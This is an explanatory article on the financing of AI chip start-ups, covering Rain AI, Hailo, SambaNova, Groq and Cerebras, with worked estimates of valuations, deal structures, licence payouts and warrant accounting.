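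### Two failures without a down round

| | Rain AI | Hailo |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | Just over $40m | About $344m |
| Last known valuation from a completed round | $90m pre-money (2022) | $1.2bn (2024) |
| Products | First customer-ready chip planned for 2025 | Several chips on sale, with little revenue |
| Deal that failed | $150m Series B at about $600m | SPAC merger after offers of around $615m |
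| Emergency loan | $3m sought | $12m borrowed |
| Outcome | Nearly all staff laid off, some patents sold to OpenAI | Whole company sold for a reported tens of millions of dollars |

Investors did not fund another round for Hailo, but its products and customers probably helped it find a buyer for the whole business. According to Globes, Danon and most of the remaining 110 employees were likely to move to Microchip. Rain had patents and engineers to offer, and OpenAI could hire engineers without buying the company.

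Neither company ever sold shares at a lower price than in its previous round. A list of completed rounds would therefore show Rain's valuation rising until 2022 and Hailo's rising until 2024, but not what happened afterward. No investor is known to have invested at the $600 million valuation that newspapers reported for Rain, so Rain did not lose about $500 million in value when the round failed.

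Hailo's fall is visible only because one of its shareholders, Delek, was listed, and even Delek's accounts gave outsiders little warning. Delek published its 2025 valuation of Hailo on 31 March 2026, more than two months after making the emergency loan, and based it on offers from SPACs. Ten weeks later, Hailo had no merger and Delek was writing off most of what remained of its investment.

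## SambaNova: a failed sale and a smaller new round

SambaNova, a California chip company, was in similar trouble to Rain and Hailo in 2025. It was running out of cash, few investors wanted to fund it, and it was discussing a sale to Intel for less than a third of its 2021 valuation. Those talks had stalled by January 2026. SambaNova then raised $350 million in February, without disclosing its valuation, and $1 billion in July at a valuation of $11 billion, more than twice its previous peak.

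### The 2021 valuation and the move to inference

Rodrigo Liang and two Stanford professors, Kunle Olukotun and Chris Ré, founded SambaNova in 2017. Software rearranges the connections inside its chip, the reconfigurable dataflow unit (RDU), to suit each AI model, so results can pass from one calculation to the next with fewer memory reads and writes. In April 2021 SambaNova announced a $676 million Series D and a valuation above $5 billion. At the time it sold systems and subscriptions for both training and running AI models.

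| Date | Round | Amount | Lead or main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Series D | $676m | SoftBank Vision Fund 2 (lead), Temasek, GIC, BlackRock, Intel Capital | $5.1bn |
| October 2025 | Advance on the next round | At least $20m | Intel Capital and funds linked to SambaNova's chairman | None set |
| February 2026 | Series E | $350m | Vista Equity Partners and Cambium Capital (leads), Intel Capital | Not published |
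| July 2026 | Series F, first part | $1bn | General Atlantic (lead), Seligman Ventures, T. Rowe Price, Capital Group | $11bn |

Customers mostly preferred Nvidia's chips, which handle a wider range of AI work, according to Reuters' *Intel pursued deals that boosted CEO Lip-Bu Tan's fortune, sources say* (2025). In April 2025 SambaNova laid off 77 people, reportedly about 15% of its staff. It tried to raise a new round, but few investors were interested because its revenue did not support its previous valuation. Bankers thought it was worth $2 billion to $3 billion at most.

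SambaNova responded by concentrating on inference, and it stopped presenting its chip only as a replacement for Nvidia's. In a design it later announced with Intel, GPUs read the prompt and SambaNova's RDUs generate the answer. Customers can therefore add SambaNova's machines to the Nvidia ones they already own, which is a much smaller change than Graphcore had asked its customers to make.

Existing investors funded the company in the meantime. In October 2025, Intel's investment arm, Intel Capital, invested $10 million and funds linked to SambaNova's chairman invested another $10 million. Both used a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which investors pay now and receive shares when the company next raises a round. The layoffs had left roughly 440 employees. Assuming each cost $25,000 a month, the $20 million would have covered less than two months of pay.

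### The talks with Intel

Lip-Bu Tan has chaired SambaNova's board since November 2017 and has been Intel's chief executive since March 2025. His venture firm, Walden International, co-led SambaNova's $56 million Series A in 2018. He was a SoftBank director when SoftBank's fund led the 2021 round, and SoftBank declined to tell Reuters whether he had a part in that decision. Just before the 2026 rounds, funds linked to Tan owned 10.9% of SambaNova and Intel Capital owned 6.8%, according to Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026).

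In the summer of 2025, Tan asked Intel to look at a deal. Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Be in Talks to Buy Chip Startup SambaNova* (2025) reported that the two companies were in preliminary talks by late October, and that SambaNova's bankers were also sounding out other buyers. Intel and SambaNova then signed a non-binding term sheet. On 12 December, Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Near $1.6 Billion Deal for Chip Firm SambaNova* (2025) put the price at about $1.6 billion including debt and reported that a deal could come as soon as January.

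Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026) reported on 21 January that SambaNova was instead looking for $300 million to $500 million from investors. Reuters reporters Dastin and Cherney later went through the filings but could not find out why the sale had failed. SambaNova had alternatives, since it had signed term sheets with financial investors by the time Bloomberg reported the $1.6 billion price. Nvidia's $20 billion deal with its rival Groq, also in December, must have made that price look low.

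Tan's conflict of interest may also have made a purchase harder. He owned SambaNova shares and so gained from a high price, while his job as head of Intel was to seek a low one. Peddie reports in *OK, no wedding, but can we still date?* that Tan recused himself from the negotiations. But Intel's finance chief, who decides on Intel Capital's investments when Tan steps aside, reports to Tan, and two people told Reuters that some Intel staff felt obliged to explore deals with companies in Tan's portfolio. Intel denies that his dealmaking is a problem and says its audit committee reviews such transactions. Intel's board had already raised the conflict when Tan proposed buying Rivos, another chip start-up he chaired.

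### Who the Intel offer would have paid

The $1.6 billion offer was about 31% of the $5.1 billion valuation. Because the offer included debt, part of the money would have gone to SambaNova's lenders. The size of that debt is not public.

SambaNova's share register and investor contracts are private, so any division of the rest is only an illustration. With an assumed $100 million of debt, $1.5 billion is left for shareholders. The other assumptions are that every investor has the standard right to get its money back once, all investors rank equally, and nobody's stake has changed since 2021. The Series D stake is calculated from the size and price of that round. The other stakes are invented, and the Series B and C total is an estimate from published fundraising totals.

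| Group | Invested | Stake | Value at the 2021 price | Paid in the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A investors | $56m | 20% | $1.02bn | $127m |
| Series B and C investors | $400m | 20% | $1.02bn | $400m |
| Series D investors | $676m | 13.3% | $676m | $676m |
| Founders and staff | – | 46.7% | $2.38bn | $297m |

The Series D investors, who paid the highest price, would have taken their money back with no return after four years, because converting to common shares would have given them only $199 million. The Series A investors would have done better by converting, more than doubling their money. They and the staff would have shared whatever remained after the later investors were repaid, so any extra debt would have come out of their portion. With $300 million of debt, the staff would have received $157 million and the Series A investors $67 million, while the other investors would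 still have recovered their full investment.

On these assumptions, the Series D investors would receive $676 million whether shareholders got $1.2 billion or $5 billion in total, so they had little reason to hold out for a better offer. The staff and the early investors, including Tan's firm, would receive more from a higher offer, so they had a strong reason to hold out.

### A round with no published price

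SambaNova soon found investors for its new round, and by 6 February it had more offers than it needed, according to Reuters' *Vista Equity Partners and Intel to lead investment in AI chip startup* (2026). Vista Equity Partners and Cambium Capital led the round. Vista is a private equity firm that says on its website that it invests only in business software, and Cambium is an early-stage venture firm. New investors also included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price. The company's announcement of the round, SambaNova (2026), lists existing investors but does not include SoftBank's Vision Fund, Temasek or GIC, all of which had bought at the 2021 price. Such lists can be incomplete, but it would be odd to leave out the previous round's lead investor if it had taken part.

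Intel became a minority investor and a partner, and planned to sell SambaNova's systems alongside its own processors. Reuters had expected Intel to invest $100 million to $150 million. Intel invested $35 million in February, in addition to converting its $10 million SAFE, and planned to add $15 million once regulators approved.

The February announcement gave no valuation. SambaNova had put its $5 billion valuation in the headline of its 2021 announcement, and it did the same with its $11 billion valuation in July 2026. An outsider could reasonably have guessed in February that the valuation had fallen, but a company may also withhold a good valuation, for example to avoid raising employees' expectations.

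The size of a round does not reveal the company's valuation either. A $350 million round could buy 7% of a company at a $5 billion post-money valuation or 35% at $1 billion. An outsider can better estimate the valuation by learning how much one investor paid and how its stake changed. Intel had to disclose both because of Tan's interest in SambaNova. Its filing calls the company only "Company D", but Dastin and Cherney identified it as SambaNova.

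Intel Capital put $45 million into the round, including the SAFE, and its stake rose from 6.8% to 8.2%. Tan's funds put in $15 million, and their stake fell from 10.9% to 9.8%. If V is the post-money valuation in millions of dollars and s is the fraction of the company that the old shares still represent, then

6.8% × s + 45/V = 8.2%

10.9% × s + 15/V = 9.8%

The solution is V = about $1.7 billion and s = about 82%. The new shares were therefore worth about $310 million, which fits a $350 million round that had not yet fully closed. Intel expected its planned $15 million investment to raise its stake from 8.2% to 9.0%, which implies a similar V. Because the published percentages are rounded, V could be between $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion.

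This calculation assumes that the SAFE converted at the same price as the new shares and that the old investors' anti-dilution clauses gave them nothing extra. The result may be too low if Intel's percentages exclude unused employee options, which headline valuations usually count. According to 董's *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, an investor told the publication that the valuation was about $2 billion.

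Either way, this was a steep down round. The existing shares were worth about $1.4 billion before the new money, so their price had fallen by roughly 73% since 2021, or more if SambaNova had issued other shares in between. Intel's offer would have paid shareholders more, unless SambaNova had at least $200 million of debt. But in the new round they kept about 82% of the company instead of selling all of it.

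Even an exact price would not include the terms of the investment. The new investors may have obtained the right to be paid before all other shareholders, which is common in down rounds. If so, the old shares were worth less than $1.4 billion.

Databases can miss such a round. Sacra's *SambaNova Systems* lists $5.1 billion as the last disclosed valuation before $11 billion. Those two figures show the company's value doubling but leave out the drop of about three quarters in its share price between them.

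### From $1.7 billion to $11 billion

Tan revealed the next round at an event in June, Hess (2026) reported in *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference*. On 8 July SambaNova (2026) announced that it had raised $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $11 billion. Quartz (2026) reported that a second part of the round would follow within weeks, but SambaNova does not appear to have announced it.

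The existing shares were worth $10 billion before this money arrived, nearly six times as much as after the February round. About 82% of them, worth $8.2 billion, were shares Intel could have bought for $1.6 billion minus debt. Investors who bought in 2021 were about 60% ahead on paper, less than the 116% rise in the headline valuation, because they now owned a smaller part of the company.

The $11 billion valuation is less reliable than the $1.7 billion one, even though it is the one SambaNova published. The new investors bought only 9% of the company, about half the share sold in February, and rounds that sell a smaller share tend to overstate a company's value more.

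### Progress or demand

SambaNova told employees in January that it had beaten its annual sales target, and in February it unveiled a new chip, the SN50. It also said its 2025 bookings and revenue were a record, but gave no figures. In June Vista announced plans for a cloud company that would use SambaNova's chips together with Intel's and Nvidia's, and Liang said the arrangement brought $3.5 billion in revenue commitments.

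The $3.5 billion commitment is the only figure large enough to matter to an $11 billion valuation. Vista co-led the February round, so it gains as a shareholder when its cloud venture makes SambaNova look more valuable. The commitment could still be entirely real. But even if SambaNova kept half of it as profit, it would earn only $1.75 billion over an unknown number of years. The existing shares had gained more than $8 billion since February, so investors must have been counting on many customers who had not yet signed.

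Some of the other customers also have ties to SambaNova or are still at an early stage. SoftBank Corp., the first buyer of the SN50, belongs to the same group as the fund that led the 2021 round. JPMorganChase, a more independent customer, chose SambaNova to run AI models on its own premises, but its infrastructure chief said the bank was "looking forward to testing" the system's speed and security.

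More deals followed in the autumn. Oracle agreed to host the SN50 in its data centres, according to *SambaNova Systems Lands Emergys Deal for Agentic AI* (Blake, 2026). SambaNova and the server maker Supermicro set a target of 10,000 chips, according to The CODEW's *Hardware Watch* (2026). A Texas supercomputing centre tripled its SambaNova installation with help from a $5 million government award, according to SambaNova (2026). These agreements came after the July round, so they cannot explain its price. SambaNova has still not published its revenue.

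Demand for inference chips explains the timing of the round better than the SN50 does. Investors who turned SambaNova down in 2025 could probably have learned about the chip under a confidentiality agreement, since a chip unveiled in February must have gone to the foundry months earlier. After they declined and before the oversubscribed round, Nvidia made its deal with Groq, and Cerebras raised $1 billion at a $23 billion valuation. Reuters (2026) also linked investors' interest to the deals involving Nvidia's rivals in *AI chip startup SambaNova raises $350 million in Vista-led round*. In July, Dina (2026) attributed the jump in valuation as much to investors' appetite as to the company itself in *SambaNova raises fresh funding at an $11bn valuation*.

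Hailo, which made chips for cameras and cars, collapsed in the same months despite the demand. SambaNova, by contrast, had a data centre product ready and had moved to inference before investors became keen on it. That move allowed it to raise money, but market conditions probably determined most of its valuation.

The $20 million or more that existing investors advanced in October 2025 may have mattered as much as either. SambaNova was close to running out of cash. If it had run out before the market improved, it would probably have had to accept Intel's offer or a worse one.

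## Groq: a valuation halved after Nvidia took its technology and staff

Nvidia's deal with Groq, another Californian company with a chip for inference, made Intel's offer for SambaNova look low. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $17 billion for a licence to Groq's technology, and it hired most of Groq's staff. Eight months later, what remained of Groq raised money at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its September 2025 valuation of $6.9 billion. Investors who bought in September probably more than doubled their money, although the two valuations alone would suggest they lost half of it in a year.

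### Five rounds in five years

Jonathan Ross, who had helped design Google's AI chip, co-founded Groq in 2016. Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), does only inference.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Revenue or forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $300m | About $1bn | Not published |
| August 2024 | $640m | $2.8bn | About $90m for 2024 (an estimate) |
| September 2025 | $750m | $6.9bn | About $500m forecast for 2025, cut from over $2bn |
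| June 2026 | $650m | Not published | Not published |
| August 2026 | $350m | $3.5bn | Not published |

The first three rounds total $1.69 billion, but Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that Groq had raised about $3.3 billion by December 2025. Small early rounds are unlikely to explain the $1.6 billion gap. The higher figure may include Saudi Arabia's $1.5 billion commitment, which was a supply contract rather than a purchase of shares.

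In 2024 Groq reportedly set out to raise $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, and it ended up raising $640 million at a higher valuation. Ross credited this to a chatbot that Groq had put on its website that February to show how fast its chips were. A developer's video of the chips producing hundreds of words in under a second spread widely online. By August, 300,000 developers were using Groq's cloud service, according to *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips* (Goldman, 2024). Most paid nothing, and only a little over 30 customers had paid access.

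The cloud service also avoided a problem that had hurt Graphcore. Like Graphcore's chip, the LPU relies on a small amount of fast on-chip memory. The newest version holds 500 megabytes, according to CBINEWS's *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026), so a model the size of GPT-3 would fill about 700 chips. Groq's cloud customers can send in questions and get answers without buying those chips or adapting software to them.

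### What the $6.9 billion valuation rested on

Sacra estimates that Groq's revenue in 2024 was about $90 million, so the September 2025 valuation was 77 times the previous year's sales. Investors were therefore paying for growth, but Groq had just sharply cut its growth forecast. Around the time of the Saudi deal, Groq had projected more than $2 billion of revenue for 2025. By July it expected just over $500 million, according to Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round*.

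Groq blamed the cut in its revenue forecast on a shortage of data centre capacity and expected to receive some of the missing revenue in 2026. Peddie's *YANK Groq yanks forecast* points to delays in the Saudi contract and to Saudi Arabia's imports of Nvidia and AMD chips. Both explanations could be true, since Saudi Arabia cannot use chips until it has data centres to house them. The cut of about $1.5 billion was the same size as the Saudi contract, which suggests most of the original forecast depended on one customer.

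Groq's share price rose despite the cut to its revenue forecast. The $6.9 billion valuation was about 3.5 times the revenue in the original forecast and almost 14 times the revenue in the new one. If investors had kept to the lower ratio after the cut, they would have valued Groq at $1.7 billion. Gulf News' *Groq, AI chip startup, raises $750 million at $6.9 billion valuation* reports that the round first closed at about $600 million, and that Groq then asked its investors to reopen it to let others join. Before the new money, the existing shares were worth $6.15 billion, 2.2 times Groq's total valuation a year earlier.

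Ross said that customers were asking for more capacity than Groq could provide, and that everything it had added in the previous month was already in use. But it is easier to sell out at prices that do not cover costs, and the cloud business had more than $64 million of expenses in 2025 against more than $40 million of revenue, according to investor documents cited by Sacra.

The valuation depended largely on one firm's judgement. Disruptive, a Dallas investment firm that already owned Groq shares, was reportedly putting more than $300 million into the round, at least 40% of the final total. By Hellmann and Thiele's reasoning, an existing investor buying so much of a round usually wants a low price. So Disruptive probably believed in the valuation, though that doesn't mean many other investors would have paid it.

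### The licence and the hiring

Nvidia and Groq announced their agreement on 24 December 2025. Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, so Groq can still use it and license it to others. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and about 90% of the staff were to join Nvidia. Groq continued as a company, and its finance chief, Simon Edwards, became chief executive. Nvidia bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

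Most reports put the price at $20 billion, but the annual report gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. The other $3 billion is probably staff compensation. Axios reported that Nvidia would replace Groq employees' unvested shares, meaning those they had not yet earned, with Nvidia stock that vests over time. Accountants normally treat such stock as pay for future work, so it would not appear in the purchase price.

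Nvidia paid in instalments. Nvidia (2026) told its shareholders that it had paid a further $2.94 billion by 26 July 2026 and still owed $986 million. It had therefore paid about 76% of the total at closing and 17% in the following months, with 6% outstanding. Axios' sources had expected investors to receive 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of the year.

Only $2.5 billion of the price was for existing technology, which Nvidia valued at what it would cost to recreate. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that no separately identifiable asset explains, and attributed this mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology. That amount would also include anything Nvidia paid to keep Groq's team from working for a competitor, so it does not prove that the engineers were worth $14 billion.

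The price had little to do with Groq's sales. Investors had worried about its revenue forecast over the summer, but Nvidia then paid 2.5 times their valuation and took over no customer contracts. Unlike the company with two months of cash in the bargaining example, Groq could also have refused a poor offer and kept operating, because it had raised $750 million three months earlier.

### How staff and investors were paid

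Groq's employees did far better than Graphcore's, whose common shares paid nothing. Axios reported that most Groq shareholders were to receive per-share payments based on the $20 billion valuation. At that price, liquidation preferences no longer matter, even if investors had put in the full $3.3 billion.

Employees moving to Nvidia got cash for their vested shares, and about 50 also got cash for their unvested shares. Start-up employees normally earn no shares until they have worked for a year. Groq dropped that rule, so recent hires also got some money. Employees who stayed at Groq got cash for their vested shares and a package that gave them a financial interest in the company.

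### Scrutiny from two senators

American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before completing a large acquisition, then wait while the authorities decide whether to review it. Hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence generally do not trigger this process. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, wrote to Nvidia in March that its Groq deal appeared designed to avoid scrutiny. They called it a "reverse acquihire", in which a large company takes a start-up's technology and key people without buying the company itself. The authorities can still review such a deal, because federal rules require them to judge a transaction by its substance if its structure is meant to avoid the law.

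The senators argue that Groq's freedom to license its technology to others is worth much less now that its engineers work for Nvidia. Their best evidence is that OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips for some tasks, but those talks ended after the deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia, about 55 times the capacity of Groq's cloud in August 2026.

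Groq kept its data centres and customers, so the letter overstates the deal when it describes Nvidia as acquiring all of Groq's assets. But the August 2026 round suggests that what Groq kept was a small part of its value. Subtracting the $1 billion that Groq raised in June and August from its $3.5 billion valuation leaves $2.5 billion for the business that Nvidia left behind. Nvidia's $17 billion was therefore about 87% of the combined $19.5 billion.

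Avoiding antitrust review was one possible reason for the structure, and tax was another. Nvidia's goodwill from the deal is tax deductible, which it usually would not be if Nvidia had bought Groq's shares. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting $14.4 billion would save Nvidia about $3 billion over time. The senators asked Nvidia whether it had chosen a licence to avoid scrutiny, but their letter did not open an investigation.

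### Why the new business needs capital again

Groq now calls itself an AI infrastructure company. It mainly runs AI models in its data centres and charges by the token, a fragment of a word that the models read or write. Groq (2026) reported in August that it had more than six million developers and 13 data centres. It also had 13 in September 2025, so its expansion so far depends largely on adding machines to buildings it already uses.

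Groq, which once designed chips to compete with Nvidia's, is becoming one of Nvidia's customers. It has 54 megawatts of data centre capacity, measured by the electricity its sites can supply, and expects to have more than 200 in 2027. Some of the new capacity will come from LPX, a rack of LPUs that Nvidia introduced in March and that uses the technology it licensed from Groq. Groq also plans to offer larger clusters of Nvidia hardware for training as well as inference.

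This saves Groq the cost of designing and taping out the next chip. But like Cerebras, it has to buy machines before it can rent them out. The $1 billion that Groq raised in 2026 would pay for an extra 146 megawatts only if each cost less than $7 million. If chips, servers and cooling cost $30 million per megawatt (an assumption, not Groq's figure), the expansion would cost $4.4 billion. Groq would then need loans, rented equipment or more funding rounds. Lenders may be more willing to fund this expansion than they were to fund chip design, because Nvidia machines with paying users are better collateral than an unfinished chip.

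Groq could have paid for all of this with a quarter of the licence money, but that money was going to its shareholders. In May 2026 Reuters, citing Axios, reported that existing investors would receive their remaining payments and could then invest in a new company, called Groq 2.0 in the report. Disruptive and the hedge fund Infinitum agreed to buy whatever the others did not want, up to the full $650 million, so the round could not fall short as Rain AI's had. The round was less than 4% of the $17 billion that investors had just received.

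### Whether August was a down round

The Next Web's *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* compares the August valuation with the previous September's and concludes that investors had halved the company's value. It attributes the drop to the loss of the founder and engineers. Groq presents the round as a new start, calling it a Series A, as a young company would. Groq LLC raised the money, while Nvidia's licence was with Groq, Inc.

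Whether the August funding was a down round depends on the price per share, which Groq has not published. If the August investors bought shares in a new company, the only earlier price to compare is June's, which is also unpublished, so August could have been an up round. If the old shares carried over into the new company, their price almost certainly fell, but only after their owners had received a payout.

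Listed companies face the same problem when they pay a very large dividend. Suppose a share trades at $100 and the company pays out $70 per share. The price drops to about $30, but the shareholder still has about $100 in stock and cash. A chart that ignores the dividend would show a 70% loss.

Groq's description is therefore more accurate for its shareholders. The Next Web's view is reasonable for the business itself, because a supplier or new employee deals only with what is left, which is worth much less than the company was in September.

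Even the $3.5 billion valuation is weak evidence of what Groq is worth. Disruptive led the August round, and its chief executive, Alex Davis, is also Groq's executive chairman, so he had an interest on both sides of the negotiation. The new money bought only 10% of the company. Nvidia's participation was still planned when Groq announced the round, and SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) notes that Groq did not disclose how much Nvidia would invest.

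### What a September investor received

An investor who put in $69 million in September 2025 would have owned 1% of Groq. The payout depends on whether shareholders divided the $17 billion recorded in Nvidia's accounts or, as Axios reported, received payments based on the $20 billion valuation. It is also unclear whether they kept any of the remaining business without investing again. The low estimate assumes they kept none of it. The high estimate gives the investor 1% of the $2.5 billion business, assuming that those who invested in June had neither gained nor lost by August.

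| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Payout from the licence | $170m | $200m |
| Stake in the remaining business | $0 | $25m |
| Total | $170m | $225m |
| Multiple of the $69m invested | 2.5 | 3.3 |

These figures ignore tax. If Groq had to pay 21% tax on the $17 billion before distributing the rest, the investor would receive $134 million, still almost double the original investment. The remaining stake makes little difference in any of these cases, so the September investment would have been very profitable even if Groq's cloud business failed completely.

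Investors from the August 2024 round did even better. An investor who paid $28 million for 1% would have owned about 0.89% after the September round, if Groq issued no other shares. That stake would have earned $152 million to $178 million from the licence, or five to six times the investment in about 16 months.

Anyone who first invested in August 2026 received no such payout. Their investment makes sense only if $3.5 billion is a reasonable price for a cloud business that was losing money when its finances last became public.

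### What Nvidia gains and what Groq risks

The deal was cheap for Nvidia, which earned $59.7 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, so $17 billion was less than a month's profit. Within three months of signing the licence, Nvidia had announced a product based on Groq's technology, and Groq had stopped being a serious competitor in chip design. Groq's cloud will now buy some of that product. If Groq spends Nvidia's planned investment on Nvidia's racks, the money will return to Nvidia as revenue. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that this kind of circular arrangement has drawn criticism elsewhere. Nvidia would also own part of the cloud company, and so would gain if it succeeds.

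Groq is in a more difficult position because it depends on Nvidia for hardware and expects some of its capital from Nvidia too. Its advantage used to be a fast chip that only Groq had. CBINEWS points out that other cloud companies could in theory build the same service with LPX racks, and suggests that Groq could stand out by adding services such as managed databases. Larger competitors can do that too, and they may get better hardware prices because they buy more.

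Groq has experience running LPUs at scale, and its new managers suit a data centre business. Its chief operating officer, Alan Rice, previously worked on data centres at Meta and at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal* (Jungco, 2026). If Nvidia's prices or delivery times became a problem, Groq could in principle design another chip, since the licence is non-exclusive. It would have to replace the engineers who left for Nvidia and find the money for another tape-out.

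## Cerebras: customers as financiers, and a price that rose and fell

Groq gave up designing chips to compete with Nvidia, but Cerebras kept selling a rival chip and relied heavily on its customers for financing. Customers paid in advance, lent the company $1 billion and took rights to its shares. Investors valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion in September 2025 and about $23 billion in February 2026. In May it listed on the stock market at $185 a share, which valued it at about $40 billion. The shares closed at $99.56 on 30 November and rose by about a quarter the next day.

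### Revenue from two related customers

Cerebras's founders told prospective shareholders that "the market wasn't ready" when the company delivered its first systems in 2020, and that only a few customers, in supercomputing and life sciences, saw the systems' value. The company's reported revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510 million in 2025.

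Most of that growth came from Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company there, provided 85% of revenue in 2024, or about $247 million. In 2025 its share dropped to 24%, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) provided 62%, or about $316 million. G42 and MBZUAI are related parties under accounting rules, and together they provided 86% of revenue in 2025, almost the same share as G42 alone the year before. All other customers combined spent about $44 million in 2024 and $71 million in 2025.

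The same two customers owed Cerebras most of the money it was due. G42 owed 91% of the total at the end of 2024, and MBZUAI owed 78% a year later. If either had paid late, Cerebras would have had few payments from other customers to rely on.

### How advance payments replace a funding round

Cerebras made an operating loss of $101 million in 2024, yet its operations brought in $452 million more cash than they used. Share-based pay explains only $59 million of the difference, and a $145 million rise in inventory should have reduced the cash. More than $600 million must have come from elsewhere, most likely from customers paying for machines before they received them. Cerebras lists customers' prepayments and loans among the ways it has paid for equipment.

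If a customer orders a $100 million system and pays $60 million when it signs, the chip company can spend that money on wafers and servers immediately, but it records no revenue until it delivers. Until then, it owes the customer the system. Unlike a bank loan, the prepayment usually carries no interest, and it doesn't dilute shareholders. Raising $452 million by selling shares would have meant giving new investors 5.6% of the company, even at the September 2025 valuation.

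But the company can spend an advance only once. When it delivers the $100 million system, it records the full amount as revenue but collects only the remaining $40 million. This may be why Cerebras's operations used $10 million of cash in 2025, even though revenue rose 76%. To keep financing itself this way, a company needs new and larger orders each year.

An advance is also much better evidence of demand than the letter of intent that OpenAI gave Rain AI, because the customer could lose the $60 million it has paid. But G42 was also an investor, so its orders were weaker evidence of what an unconnected buyer would pay.

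G42's stake also delayed Cerebras's first attempt to list. Cerebras applied in September 2024, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that checks foreign investments for security risks, reviewed the stake. Cerebras withdrew its application in October 2025. A company with two months of cash would have run out of money during a delay that long, but Cerebras had its customers' money and could still raise more privately. When it later listed, it sold shares at about five times their September 2025 price.

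### The OpenAI contract

In December 2025 Cerebras signed a contract with OpenAI worth about 40 times its own revenue for that year. OpenAI agreed to pay more than $20 billion over several years for 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity. The two companies also agreed to design future AI models and chips to suit each other.

OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to help it build the capacity, compared with the nearly 20% Hailo paid on its emergency loan. OpenAI can waive the interest in some circumstances. Cerebras must repay the loan in equal instalments over three years, starting after it delivers the first 250 megawatts and finishing by the end of 2032.

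But the loan is much less secure than a funding round, because investors who buy shares cannot ask for their money back. Cerebras has to deliver capacity in stages by set dates, and OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract if Cerebras is late or its service is poor enough. If the contract ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately. OpenAI can also take control of whatever money remains in the loan account. If Cerebras is seriously late, it could lose its largest customer and $1 billion of its cash at the same time.

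The contract gave Cerebras a large customer outside Abu Dhabi, but it also restricts what Cerebras can sell to certain named competitors of OpenAI.

### What the warrant is worth

OpenAI also received a warrant, which is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price. It covers 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, so OpenAI could buy all of them for $334. The warrant vests in stages as the companies meet agreed conditions. If it had fully vested at the listing, OpenAI would have owned about 13% of Cerebras.

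The value of the warrant depends almost entirely on Cerebras's share price:

| Share price | Value of the full warrant | Compared with a $20bn contract |
|---|---|---|
| About $36 (September 2025, estimated) | $1.2bn | 6% |
| $99.56 (30 November 2026) | $3.3bn | 17% |
| $185 (listing price) | $6.2bn | 31% |
| About $386 (highest price so far) | $12.9bn | 65% |

In effect, the warrant is a discount that Cerebras's shareholders pay for. At the listing price, OpenAI would get $20 billion of computing at a net cost of about $13.8 billion. The discount grows when investors become more enthusiastic about Cerebras, and the OpenAI contract was one of the main reasons for their enthusiasm.

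Amazon's cloud division, AWS, negotiated a much smaller warrant when it agreed in March 2026 to put Cerebras systems in its own data centres. AWS can buy up to 2.7 million shares at $100 each, but most of them only if it purchases far more than its initial lease. At the listing price, the warrant was worth about $229 million. On 30 November, exercising it would have been pointless because the shares traded slightly below $100. OpenAI got a much better deal, even allowing for the size of its order, because its warrant, unlike AWS's, keeps most of its value when the share price falls.

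### Why a warrant reduces revenue

Under American accounting rules, shares that a company gives a customer in return for its business count as a reduction in price. If a customer pays $100 million in cash for computing and receives shares worth $15 million, the company reports revenue of $85 million. The company generally values the shares as of the date it grants them, so later changes in the share price do not affect its revenue.

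Cerebras reported revenue of $210.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, after deducting $36.4 million for customers' warrants, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). The deduction reduced revenue by about 15%, from $247.2 million. Cerebras also publishes "core" revenue, which adds back the deduction but excludes some costs that it passes on to customers. Core revenue was $230.9 million, which implies about $16 million in passed-on costs.

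Core revenue is a reasonable guide to how much business Cerebras is doing. But an investor who uses it should add the warrant's 33.4 million shares to the share count. Otherwise they count all the revenue from OpenAI but ignore part of what Cerebras gave up to get it.

### The 2025 profit

Cerebras reported a net profit of $237.8 million for 2025, after a loss of $481.6 million in 2024. Its operating loss, however, grew from $101 million to $146 million.

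The profit came from a contract to sell shares at a later date on terms agreed in advance. Suppose a company promises to sell 10 million shares for $15 each, and the shares then rise to $35. The promise costs existing shareholders $200 million, and the company records that amount as a loss and a liability. If the liability later shrinks or the contract ends, the company records a gain. Neither the loss nor the gain involves money from customers.

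| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported net profit or loss | –$481.6m | $237.8m |
| Remove the effect of the share contract | +$401.3m | –$363.3m |
| Remove share-based pay | +$58.6m | +$49.8m |
| Adjusted loss | –$21.8m | –$75.7m |

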